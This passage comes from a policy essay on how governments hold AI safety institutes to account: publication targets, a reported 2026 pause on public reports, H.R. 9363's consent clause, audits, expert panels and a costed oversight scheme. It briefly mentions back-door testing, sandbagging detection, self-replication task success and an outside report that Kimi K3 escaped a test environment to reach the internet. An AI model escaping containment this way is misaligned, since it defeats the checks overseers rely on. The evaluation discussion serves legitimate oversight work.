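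The percentage of time spent on long projects could be misleading. Suppose an institute has 40 staff, 12 of whom work on projects longer than a year. It receives money for more testing and grows to 70 staff, with 14 on long projects. The share on long projects has fallen from 30% to 20%, even though two more people work on them. A fall from 12 people to eight would be much more worrying.

Even then, managers might have been right to move the four researchers if, for example, a developer had released a model with alarming abilities that needed testing. Moves that followed important releases would suggest a response to danger. If researchers at the US center moved to report-writing every August and returned in October, the annual deadline would be a more likely cause.

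Comparing the two institutes might help if Congress adopted a target for reports and Britain did not. But with only one institute on each side, any other change, such as UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, could explain a difference between them. A better comparison would be between teams inside the US center whose work counted towards the target and teams whose work did not, though even these teams would share managers and a budget.

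Time records would also miss projects that researchers never dared to propose. Groen-Xu and Coveney write that academics at leading universities told them they were under pressure not to enter new research areas, because results "would take too long for the next REF". An evaluator would have to ask an institute's researchers, preferably in confidence, which ideas they had dropped and why. Those interviews should start before a target takes effect, because researchers who already dislike the target might blame it for projects they would have abandoned anyway.

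## Which findings get published, and who decides

NIST's proposed target counts only published reports, so the US center gets no credit for a test until someone, often not one of the testers, approves publication. A developer may own the information, a security agency may want to classify it, or a senior official may find it awkward. In June 2026 Trump administration officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its model assessments, although several have appeared since.

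### Finished work that earns no credit

The center may not intend some of its most useful findings for the public. NIST lists an agreement for the center to evaluate AI for the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying. If testers found a flaw and the GSA rejected the model, the test would have directly changed a decision, which few published reports do. But the GSA might have good commercial reasons to keep the finding private, and NIST's count would omit it.

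Inconclusive tests also tend to stay unpublished, because "we found nothing" makes a dull report. Suppose the center tests 20 models for back doors with a method that wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Even if none has a back door, the method has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. If staff published only alarming results, the public might see one false alarm and none of the 19 correct results. A target for the number of reports could help, because a dull result would count as much as an alarming one.

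Findings that embarrass a company are harder to publish, because the company may be able to block them. Suppose an institute tests six open-weight and six closed models and finds a serious problem in three of each. It publishes all its findings on the open-weight models but needs the developers' consent to publish those on the closed ones. The developers consent to all three favourable reports but only one of the three unfavourable ones.

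| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 6 | 6 |
| Models with a serious problem | 3 | 3 |
| Reports published | 6 | 4 |
| Published reports that describe a serious problem | 3 | 1 |
| Share of published reports that describe a serious problem | 50% | 25% |

Readers would think closed models were half as likely to have a serious problem, when both groups were equally likely to have one. The institute would have published ten reports, two more than NIST's target for 2027. Managers who had already met the target would have less reason to push for the two missing reports, even though the target did not cause the developers' refusals. If they expected a refusal, they might not test a closed model at all.

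### The June instruction

The center was already in some disorder by the summer of 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down its web page about the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

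A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of the Journal's story, the instruction came amid fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. She did not explain the pause, so the security reasons are plausible but not official.

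There was also a quarrel about territory. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that the center was already doing.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and companies. Both reports he cited were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

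Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He objected that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed the center to study both and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why the center "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports", although his letter quoted from a report the center had published in July.

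On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought closeness to the White House could bring the center more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, according to ABC News.

### What the center has published since

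The center still published some model assessments after the June instruction. NIST's website lists three, and the table shows them beside the earlier ones from the center's time as CAISI.

| Model | Developer | Date of the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | Published 30 September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Tested November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Published 1 May 2026 |
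| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Published 17 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI | Published 23 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Published in late August 2026 or later |

The last date is an estimate. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, the files people need to run the model themselves, for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST's description of the assessment mentions the weights' release, so the center probably published it after 28 August.

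The Associated Press's claim is wrong if taken literally, but several narrower versions of it could be right. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the pause, or lifted it for them by mid-July. The center may have published nothing for some weeks before the story appeared. Or the story may partly reflect Khanna's complaint about censorship, since the story dates Congress's questions to August. That complaint fits the record, because censorship was among the headline findings of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in 2025, while the summaries of the two July reports do not mention it.

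All six assessments are of Chinese models, and three came out before the instruction, so the instruction cannot have created this focus. If it blocked reports on American models, probably nobody outside government had seen them. But NIST's list appears to omit the Kimi K2 Thinking assessment, so it may omit others. The list does include a joint pre-release test of a model from when the American and British bodies were both called AI safety institutes.

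American models appear in the recent reports, mostly for comparison. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. For this comparison, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which almost certainly required the developers' help. Even a report on a Chinese model may therefore depend on American companies' goodwill.

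The published findings were only partly flattering to the United States. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in May the best Chinese model CAISI had tested was about eight months behind the US frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was only six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

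### Could eight Chinese models meet the target?

The center could probably publish eight reports in a year without assessing any American models. In the financial year that ended in September 2026, it published four assessments, or five if the GLM-5.3 assessment came out in time, all of Chinese models. NIST forecasts four reports in 2027 without its requested increase and eight with it. To publish eight, the center would have to roughly double its recent output.

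Speed does not seem to be the obstacle. The center finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model came out and published it nine days later. Its Kimi K3 assessment appeared within a week of the model's release, but the testers called it preliminary, and they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. At one report a month, a team assessing one model at a time would cover eight models in eight months.

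The supply of models matters more. Z.ai released two within two months, and the center could meet the target with only four companies that each released two models worth testing per year. A strict definition of "frontier" might exclude some of these models, but NIST also wants the new money to pay for analysis of Chinese AI, so the center could easily justify testing them.

Eight such reports would be useful, because criminals can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, which suggests it could break into a small, poorly defended network by itself if somebody gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one might be harder. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten, but the report gives those figures without naming them. If the center published eight reports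 like this one in a year, it would meet its target while telling the public little about the world's most capable models.

### Publication under H.R. 9363

The June draft of a U.S. House of Representatives bill would give the center a legal basis and let its director decide which evaluations to publish. The director "may" publish evaluations of American and foreign models "as the Director determines appropriate", but must publish the center's standards, guidelines and best practices. A director who published no evaluations would therefore still comply with this part of the bill.

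The draft gives the choice to the director rather than the White House or the NSA, but this would probably be weak protection against an instruction like the one in June. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the draft does not limit the Secretary's power to dismiss one. After Burns's four days in the job, a new director would understand the risk of dismissal even without a written order.

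A separate clause bars the center from publishing information that a developer provides for the center's work, unless the developer consents. Nobody could obtain that information under the Freedom of Information Act, and no federal, state or local government body could use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

The draft does not make clear whether test results count as information the developer "provided". The center might argue that they don't, because it produced the results itself. The developer might answer that the center could not have produced them without the model, technical documents and special access that it supplied. A cautious official would ask for the developer's consent before publishing. Staff would not need to ask anyone about an open-weight model they had downloaded, so reports on those models would be easier to publish, and the center could more easily use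 them to raise its count of reports.

A good argument for the confidentiality clause is that companies share models voluntarily and would share less if a rival, a journalist or a regulator could read what they handed over. If a company refused access, the center could not write a report at all, whereas a private report may lead the developer to fix a flaw. The drafters could protect a developer's own documents and still let the center publish a short statement of its findings, but the June text does not make that distinction. The committee also had a substitute text before it, so the version it approved may differ.

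### What UK AISI names and what it leaves out

UK AISI has no published target for reports, but it also selects what the public sees. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarised two years of testing. The report mostly combines results from many models, and the institute said it did not mean to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The institute also withheld the details of its most dangerous test tasks to prevent misuse.

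Combined results can still be alarming. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. On a set of tasks a model would have to complete to copy itself, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These figures help a minister who wants to know where AI is heading, but are less useful to a company choosing a product. For certain harmful requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as they did for another, and the two were released six months apart. The institute names neither model in its summary, so a customer could not avoid the weaker one and its developer would face no public pressure to improve it.

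Much of the institute's work goes to a smaller audience. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes findings that feed into daily work with AI companies, national security agencies and foreign counterparts. The companies later publish some of those findings. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US center. The US center might have found fewer, or it might have reported them to the companies in confidence. Developers write these documents, so they presumably make the final decision on what to include.

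UK AISI has no power to compel access to models, but it publishes named results for some closed models, including leading American ones. In the spring of 2026 it released hacking evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. The institute later said the two models represented some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began.

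These named reports, however, were mainly about capabilities. A developer may not mind an official statement that its model is unusually capable, because customers want capable models, but a report that its safeguards are weak is purely bad news for it. The examples are too few to show that UK AISI avoids naming companies when it finds weak safeguards, but a metric that counted both kinds of report equally would give it no reason to take on the more difficult kind.

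Joint work might make findings harder to suppress, because either government could publish them. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on NIST's website only six weeks after the reported pause. A joint report on a closed American model would test this much better, but the two institutes do not seem to have published one in 2026.

### Dangerous details and awkward conclusions

Institutes can legitimately keep some findings secret, such as a working jailbreak that the developer has not yet fixed. They also have to withhold some test questions, because developers could train future models on them.

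These reasons usually apply to the details of a finding. An institute could publish that it had found a serious flaw in a named model, wait for the developer to fix it, and never explain how the attack worked. But a few conclusions are dangerous in themselves. If attackers learned that one widely used model had very weak safeguards against biological misuse, they would know which model to target, even without instructions. Delaying publication until the developer fixed the safeguards would make sense, but an indefinite delay would be harder to defend.

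The security case for the June pause is strongest for tests of models like Mythos, because those tests could reveal how far the abilities of unreleased systems had advanced. It is harder to apply to what the center published afterward, including its finding that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. Nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so if weak safeguards were too dangerous to mention, this finding should have been among the first to stay secret.

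A security official could reply that publishing findings is more useful when a model cannot be repaired. The government can warn an American developer privately, but everyone who might face an attack from a Chinese open-weight model needs a public warning. This is a reasonable argument for treating the two differently, but it does not explain why a short summary of an American model's results should stay secret after the developer has repaired the model.

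Security cannot easily explain the missing censorship results either, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a Chinese model avoids certain political questions. Political favouritism is also a weak explanation, since the results would embarrass China and the administration had asked for them. Perhaps the staff ran out of time or had orders to concentrate on hacking. Outsiders can mistake ordinary causes like these for deliberate selection.

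### Would a target make silence visible?

There are two ways to read these events. One is that the danger comes from requiring a set number of reports. A center that needs eight will prefer models that are easy to obtain and findings that no company or official will oppose, even if nobody orders it to. The other is that political direction is the danger and a public target would help, because officials who silenced the center would have to explain to Congress why it had published two reports instead of eight.

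So far the evidence favours the second reading. The center had no published target when it chose Chinese models for all six assessments, so a target cannot have caused the choice. Officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. Budd asked the White House to let it publish, and Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the block. Both men would have had a firmer basis for their requests if they could have cited a stated goal rather than newspaper stories.

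But NIST's count would not have revealed the pause. The center's four or five assessments in the 2026 financial year would have met the four that NIST forecasts for 2027 if funding does not increase. An official who wanted to suppress findings about American models could let reports on Chinese models continue and cite the total as proof that nothing had changed. A complete halt would show up as a total of zero, so a sensible official would probably avoid one.

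The two dangers could reinforce each other. Managers under orders to avoid a subject would still have to produce eight reports, so they would move staff to permitted subjects. Without a target, the same staff might have continued the forbidden tests for use inside government. A target that counted only reports on closed models would reveal the gap, but developers could then make the center miss the target by refusing consent.

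Outsiders can already check some of this. They can compare the subjects of successive reports and see that the headlines on censorship disappeared. They can compare the center's list with the main American developers' releases, and with what UK AISI and the developers publish about the same models. They can also repeat some tests on open-weight models, because ExploitBench, used in the Kimi K3 assessment to measure how well a model turns software flaws into attacks, is public. In his letter, Khanna mentions outside testers who reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the internet, a danger not described in the July assessment.

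Outsiders cannot check what the center tested but did not publish, and they cannot easily read the rules for deciding what to publish. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still not public on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that month with a non-profit group that had sued for them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that staff cuts and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

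The most useful missing number is how many assessments the center completed. Eight published reports out of nine completed would suggest that the public was seeing most of the work. Publishing only eight of 40 might be proper if the other 32 contained dangerous details, but someone with access to them would have to confirm that they did.

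## Other ways to hold an institute to account

A yearly target is only one way for a government to check on a public body. Governments have also used independent audits, goals stated in words rather than numbers, expert panels, legal protection from ministers, laws that expire and fixed publication dates. Nobody seems to have evaluated any of these at an AI safety institute, so their likely effects there can only be inferred from other fields.

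### Several indicators and no targets

The smallest change would be to track more than one number. If Congress saw both the number of reports and the average staff time per report, splitting one study into three would raise the count but lower the average. Congress could also check the share of reports on closed models to see whether staff were relying on models that are easy to obtain.

Extra numbers can also mislead. *Performance Measures*, American government advice on assessing basic science, warns that small counts vary too much from year to year to be used safely in a short summary. Suppose an institute finds an average of eight serious flaws in AI models a year, each independently of the others. In more than a third of years it would find five or fewer, or 11 or more, even if its ability to test models had not changed.

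An institute could publish numbers without setting targets for them. The National Science Foundation does this for part of its work. Its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* separates performance goals, which have measurable targets, from other indicators that only provide context. If the share of the US center's reports that covered closed models fell from half to a fifth, a committee could ask whether companies had refused access, but the center would not have missed a target.

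Publishing indicators without setting targets should reduce threshold effects and rushing, because staff gain nothing by reaching a particular number. But an indicator is useful only if somebody asks about it, and legislators may lose interest in figures that never produce a pass or a fail. They may also start treating last year's figure as an unofficial target. An institute with ten indicators can nearly always find one that has improved, so it should have to publish the same set every year.

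Stable definitions matter just as much. The U.S. House draft of H.R. 9363 would give the center's director 180 days to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system", which would make it harder to stretch the term later. However, the director could update the definition at any time, including late in the financial year to help meet a target. Congress could prevent this by having changes apply only from the following financial year.

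### Surprise checks and independent audit

Bevan and Hood think telling managers exactly what inspectors will measure almost invites gaming. They suggest that inspectors publish their procedure in advance but the details only afterwards. Similarly, drivers may know where speed cameras are, but not which are switched on or what speed triggers them.

An auditor could announce that it would check one aspect of every evaluation an AI institute ran that year, such as the search for cheating, the effort to draw out a model's abilities or the statistics. It would choose the aspect at random after the year ended. Skimping on any of them would be risky, so the audit would mainly discourage the shortcuts that a quota for reports encourages.

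Bevan and Hood also want auditors to check performance data regularly, since nobody did so systematically for English hospitals. They mention a proposal by the public management scholar Robert Behn for a permanent office of performance data. They also favour in-person visits, partly because staff talk to visitors. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip from an employee. An AI safety researcher who thought that managers had cut a test short might tell a visiting auditor about it, and that concern would never appear in a spreadsheet.

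They did not test these ideas, which they expected to reduce gaming but not end it. Some of the best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from Indonesia, where the economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment on road building in more than 600 villages. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. But officials also gave more jobs on the projects to their relatives, which the auditors were less likely to penalise. The experiment is better evidence for frequent audits than for unpredictable ones. Its results also may not carry over to AI safety institutes, because a weak test of an AI model is harder to recognise than stolen building materials.

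The main difficulty with surprise checks would be finding people with the expertise to do them. An ordinary auditor could confirm that a report exists, but few people outside the institutes and the developers could tell whether a team had tried hard enough to make a model reveal a dangerous ability. Outsiders would also need access to closed models, and a developer might refuse to give it. Staff who expect a surprise check may also spend a lot of time documenting trivial decisions.

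### Goals in words

GPRA lets an agency put a programme's goals in words when it cannot sensibly put them into numbers, but the programme can still fail. *Title 31, U.S. Code (Selected)* (2011) requires the agency to describe both a minimally effective programme and a successful one, and to state in its yearly update whether the programme fell short of either description.

For the US center, a year might count as minimally effective if the center tested the most important new models for known dangers and told developers and agencies in time for them to act. In a successful year, it would also find a serious danger that existing tests missed or develop a method that other testers adopted. People could disagree about what counts as serious, but splitting one study into three reports would not help the center meet either standard.

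NSF used the exception from the start. It counted its goal for discoveries as met if its grants led to important discoveries and new techniques, whether or not anyone had expected them. NSF reported that committees of outside experts judged about 40% of its programmes in 1999. By 2002 it had added more detailed indicators. It counted its goal for training scientists and educating the public as met if a committee saw significant achievement on four of seven indicators.

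According to GAO's *Government Performance and Results Act* (2000), all 43 outside reports rated NSF successful at making discoveries in 1999, and 42 of 43 rated it successful at putting discoveries to use. NSF met all five of its goals for outcomes that year. But it met only 12 of its 18 goals for managing grants and running the agency, many of which were numerical. GAO found that some panels relied on anecdotes and others gave no examples.

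The pattern continued under a new committee that judged the whole agency. In 2004 the committee unanimously found that NSF had succeeded on every indicator it assessed (NSF, 2004). In 2005 it withheld approval on one indicator, for NSF's work with people (NSF, 2005). *Report of the Advisory Committee for GPRA Performance Assessment FY 2009* (Spencer and Dawes, 2009) recorded another unanimous finding of success, on all three goals.

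NSF may have been very good, but it also had about 30,000 active awards in 2002. If only one in 1,000 produced an important discovery in a given year, NSF would have had 30 to describe. An institute with 20 research projects and the same success rate would have a 2% chance of even one. A small institute could therefore find it very hard to meet a broad description that a large funder would almost always meet.

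NSF staff also chose the evidence, picking noteworthy results, known as "nuggets", for the committee to read. The NSF Office of Inspector General objected in its *Audit of NSF's Committees of Visitors* (2003) that these could not represent the whole portfolio, and favoured a random sample. The committee had already questioned the method, and NSF had replied that statistical sampling "is not designed to select outstanding examples", which was true but did not address the concern. After the audit, NSF agreed to explain in its performance reports how it chose the examples. Six years later the committee still relied mainly on highlights written by staff, although it asked NSF to use several measures over several time scales.

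Goals stated in words rather than numbers keep long research projects from being judged by a yearly count, but they also make it easier to present a mediocre year as a good one. An institute that used them would need someone else to choose the examples used to judge its work.

### Expert review

The National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999) proposed that experts judge research in progress by its quality compared with other work in the field, its relevance to the agency's mission, and its leadership, meaning whether it is among the best in the world. It recommended that specialists judge quality, potential users help judge relevance, and an international panel compare the work with research elsewhere.

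At an AI institute, specialists might judge whether a method for detecting sandbagging works, while hospital security managers and biosecurity officials judge whether the results would help them. Quality and leadership change slowly, so the National Academies thought an agency could do a full review every few years, with brief updates in between. This schedule would suit a two-year project much better than a yearly count. Work with a practical aim, such as building software for running tests, could still have annual milestones.

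The National Academies' *Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act for Research* (2001) looked at how the five agencies that provided most federal research money had responded to the act. It still described expert review as the most effective method of evaluating research and suggested a three-year schedule. But officials who oversaw the agencies wanted to understand better how panels reached their verdicts, and it was unclear whether Congress used the results. Congress could also be inconsistent. When one agency tied its report more closely to its budget, a committee asked for the old format back, while another agency had the opposite experience.

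Panels seem to help managers. NSF's inspector general looked at 40 recommendations that panels had made in 2001. Managers said they had acted on 24, and had either rejected the other 16 as impractical or were already doing something similar. Panels also notice things that no count would reveal. One told NSF that a programme had made "very conservative funding decisions", mostly in favour of well-known laboratories. But when another panel asked for more high-risk projects, managers replied that these would displace proposals with better scores.

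NSF did not require managers to record what they did about the advice. Five of the 11 division directors whom the inspectors interviewed for the audit had been in a different position when the panels met. An AI institute has a similar problem with turnover, because many of its researchers leave for a company or university after only a few years.

The US center is part of NIST, and National Academies panels have reviewed NIST's laboratories in this way since 1959. The panels visit the laboratories, talk to staff, compare the work with the best elsewhere, and consider whether the staff and equipment are adequate and whether results reach the people who need them. They publish their advice but do not set budgets, so laboratories have less reason to make their work look better than it is than they would if a poor review reduced their funding. However, NIST requests the reviews, and there seems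 to be no rigorous study of whether they improve its research.

Finding independent reviewers would be harder in AI. Even at NSF, which could draw on every university in the country, more than half of the 21 reviewers in 2009 also sat on its other advisory committees. Many of the people who could judge an unusual method for testing advanced AI work for the developers, for an institute or for a group that receives its grants. The institutes' own staff have similar backgrounds. Transformer notes that the US center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. A panel of such people would understand the work but might share the staff's blind spots.

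The National Academies advised agencies to balance knowledge with independence. An institute's review panel could combine AI specialists with statisticians, toxicologists and computer security experts, who know how tests fail in their own fields. The institute could also let somebody else choose the panel. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which a federal body would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies so that companies could not pick their own. Fees from companies that opted in would help pay for this system, so its designers would have to make sure the fees did not buy influence.

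### Protected autonomy

Another approach is to give researchers more freedom by law and accept less control. Britain did this in 2022 with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. The Act that created ARIA lets it give weight to research with a high risk of failure and prevents ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years. ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and the usual rules on public procurement.

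ARIA was designed for risky research, but it still reports a good deal and has a target for the number of programmes it launches. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) compares its results with three objectives for the year. ARIA aimed to invite applications for seven new programmes and did so for eight. All eight were supposed to meet diversity standards in their early stages, but only six met the standard for gender and only three met the one for geography.

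ARIA does not try to spend its whole budget. Parliament authorised £183.9 million for 2025–26, and ARIA spent £152.3 million. It says that it changes funding during the year as evidence arrives, expanding some programmes and stopping others. In 2025–26 it changed the direction of part of its programme on safe AI and doubled its investment in a programme on cheaper computing. This approach should reduce both the rush to spend before a deadline and the temptation to keep funding a failing project so that it looks successful.

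The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts, and Parliament can question its leaders. An outside reviewer is assessing how well the board works, with findings due in the next annual report. These checks can't show whether ARIA's research is better than what a conventional funder would have supported. It is probably too soon to know, because ARIA's research spending rose from £16.5 million in 2024–25 to £128.5 million in 2025–26. The study of biologists with long, flexible grants is better evidence for autonomy than anything ARIA has done so far.

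UK AISI could benefit from some of the same protection, since it was renamed and its home department was divided within two years. ARIA is also roughly similar in size, with 86 staff. But ARIA mostly pays other people to do research and can wait years for results, while UK AISI also has to warn ministers about a model that may come out next week. Legal separation from the government could make it harder for the institute to exchange secret information with security agencies.

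Autonomy also makes it more important to know who is in charge. ARIA's board includes Max Jaderberg, a senior executive at Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is one of ARIA's outside advisers. ARIA publishes its board members' interests. Such ties may be useful to a research funder, but they would be a more serious problem for a body that tests Google's models, especially if journalists could not use freedom of information law to examine its decisions.

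Nor does a guaranteed lifespan guarantee independence. Ministers still appoint ARIA's chair and chief executive, and its money comes from a government department.

### Renewal after a fixed term

The June draft of H.R. 9363 would end the center's legal basis five years after the bill became law, unless Congress renewed it. The center would have a clearer future than it has now, and Congress would have to decide by a known date whether it was still worth keeping.

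Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law of this kind in 1976, and about 35 American states had followed by the early 1980s. By 1990 around a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much time. The agencies that legislators closed were often small or inactive. Texas, which has a permanent commission and staff for its reviews, has kept the system and used it to merge, reorganise or abolish dozens of agencies. It is hard to tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway, but an expiry date seems to work best when someone is assigned to prepare for it.

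The June draft does not require such a review. It only lets the Commerce Secretary study whether the center should move within the department and what money and powers it needs. Congress could instead ask GAO to examine the center's work in the fourth year, with access to unpublished tests. A review every five years would leave room for long projects and avoid the yearly rush.

A five-year expiry could create a larger rush in the fourth year, as British research assessments seem to have done on a smaller scale. It also gives companies a chance to bargain. The law on drug review fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its new performance goals with drug companies before Congress votes. Congress has always renewed the law, since letting it lapse would cost the FDA much of the money that pays its reviewers. If AI companies disliked the center, they could lobby against renewal or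 do nothing and hope that Congress ran out of time. Congress would also still decide the center's budget every year, so a five-year law would not give its researchers five years of secure funding.

### Release dates set in advance

Under any of these designs, a finished report might still go unpublished. The code of practice for British official statistics addresses this problem by letting statisticians decide what to publish and when. They normally announce the date at least four weeks ahead, and everybody receives the figures at the same time, usually 9.30 in the morning. The UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than a minister, enforces the code and can criticise politicians who misuse the numbers.

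Early access has been the weak point. Until July 2017, ministers and officials could see many figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) up to 24 hours before the public. Shortly before a release, British asset prices often moved in the direction the figures would justify, which suggested that somebody was leaking them. Economists found that these early movements largely disappeared after the ONS ended the practice. This shows that publication rules can change behaviour, although leaking a figure is a different problem from never publishing a report.

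An AI institute could commit to publishing a short summary of every evaluation within 90 days of giving the results to the developer. Computer security researchers often set a similar deadline when they find a software flaw, because it gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. Ministers might see the summary a day early but could not change it or move the deadline. If the White House had ordered a pause like the one in June 2026 under such a rule, missed deadlines would have revealed it without anonymous sources.

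AI test results can't follow a fixed monthly schedule as inflation figures do, because nobody can say exactly when a difficult test will be finished. The 90 days should begin when the team finishes its work, so the release date doesn't become another deadline to rush for. The rule would also need a way to delay findings that are too dangerous to publish. A director could send these to a reviewer with security clearance, who would check the reasons for the delay and set a date to reconsider it.

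Companies might object more strongly than officials. A strict publication rule could conflict with the consent clause in H.R. 9363, and an institute that followed it could lose access to the models it most needs to test. It might help if the institute and developers agreed on the form of the summary before testing starts, because nobody would know yet whether the results would be embarrassing.

### A worked scheme for 100 staff

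An institute could combine several of these ideas. The example below is for an invented institute with 100 technical staff, roughly the size of UK AISI, that finishes about 20 evaluations a year. All the figures in the example are assumptions.

Staff enter each evaluation in a register before starting it, with its purpose and expected finishing date. Every year the institute publicly reports how many evaluations it started, finished and published, how often companies refused access, and how staff divided their time between short and long projects, but there are no targets for these figures.

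After the year ends, an outside auditor picks four of the 20 finished evaluations at random, and independent specialists read the records, look for shortcuts and repeat some of the tests. If staff had taken shortcuts on ten of the evaluations, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If they had taken shortcuts on only one, the chance would be 20%. The checks should therefore discourage habitual shortcuts but would miss most isolated ones.

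Every three years, a panel reviews the institute's research for quality, relevance and leadership. It chooses some projects at random, including ones that failed, so that managers cannot show it only their successes. The institute must record what it does about the panel's advice.

Finally, the institute keeps a log of findings it has withheld. Each entry gives the reason, the name of the person who made the decision and the date of the next review. The institute publishes only the parts of the log that are safe to release. A reviewer with security clearance reads the full version and can tell a parliamentary committee if a reason seems inadequate.

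Suppose the institute starts 21 evaluations in a year that ends on 31 March. One is a large study of whether a model helps untrained people carry out a safe substitute for dangerous laboratory work. It is due to finish in January, but the developer changes the model in December, so the team has to repeat several weeks of sessions and finishes in May.

Under a target, managers might have published whatever they had at the end of March. Here the year's report lists the study as unfinished and gives the original date, the new date and the reason. Since people are already using the model, the team sends the developer its early findings in February. The completed study joins the following year's evaluations, from which the auditor draws the next sample. To prevent managers from hiding weak work by listing it as unfinished indefinitely, any study more than six months late goes automatically to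 the outside specialists, but this one is only four months late.

In August another team finds a way to get dangerous biological advice from a closed model. The developer cannot fix the flaw within 90 days, so in November the director decides to withhold the summary. The reviewer agrees, looks again in February and allows another three months. At the end of the year the public log lists 21 evaluations started, 20 finished, 19 published and one withheld because of an unfixed flaw. It does not name the model or the month of the test, because attackers might use either to work out which model to target.

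If a minister had blocked the finding because it embarrassed a company, the log would have had to include the minister's name and a reason, and the reviewer could have objected. A minister could still ignore the objection. A minister could also avoid the log by ordering staff to stop the test before it finished, but the register would show that the test had begun.

The outside specialists find that one of the four evaluations in their sample stopped too early and understated what the model could do, and the institute corrects its report. The sample is too small to show that a quarter of the institute's work is unreliable, since the result is consistent with anywhere from 1 to 15 of the 20 evaluations being flawed. The finding is a good reason to investigate what went wrong, but a poor basis for scoring the institute or cutting its budget.

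The table shows the estimated yearly cost, assuming a day's work costs £600 for staff and £1,000 for outsiders. The estimate includes £25,000 of computing for each evaluation that the specialists re-examine, and the cost of the research review is spread over three years.

| Part of the scheme | Staff days | Outsiders' days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, counts and annual report | 60 | 0 | £36,000 |
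| Re-examination of four evaluations | 40 | 80 | £204,000 |
| Research review | 40 | 20 | £44,000 |
| Log of withheld findings | 20 | 10 | £22,000 |
| Total | 160 | 110 | £306,000 |

The staff time is about 0.7% of the 22,000 days that 100 people work in a year, and the money is less than 0.5% of a £66 million budget. The research review would take 120 staff days in the year it happened. This is more than the average of about 76 days that NSF staff spent on each of 18 panels in 2001, because it includes time for security checks and arranging access to closed models.

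The table may leave out the largest drawbacks. The outside specialists could otherwise be testing models themselves, and developers would have to trust more strangers with their secrets. A center that finished only eight evaluations a year could save money by having outsiders re-examine only two. But if two of the eight were flawed, the sample would have only a 46% chance of including at least one of them.
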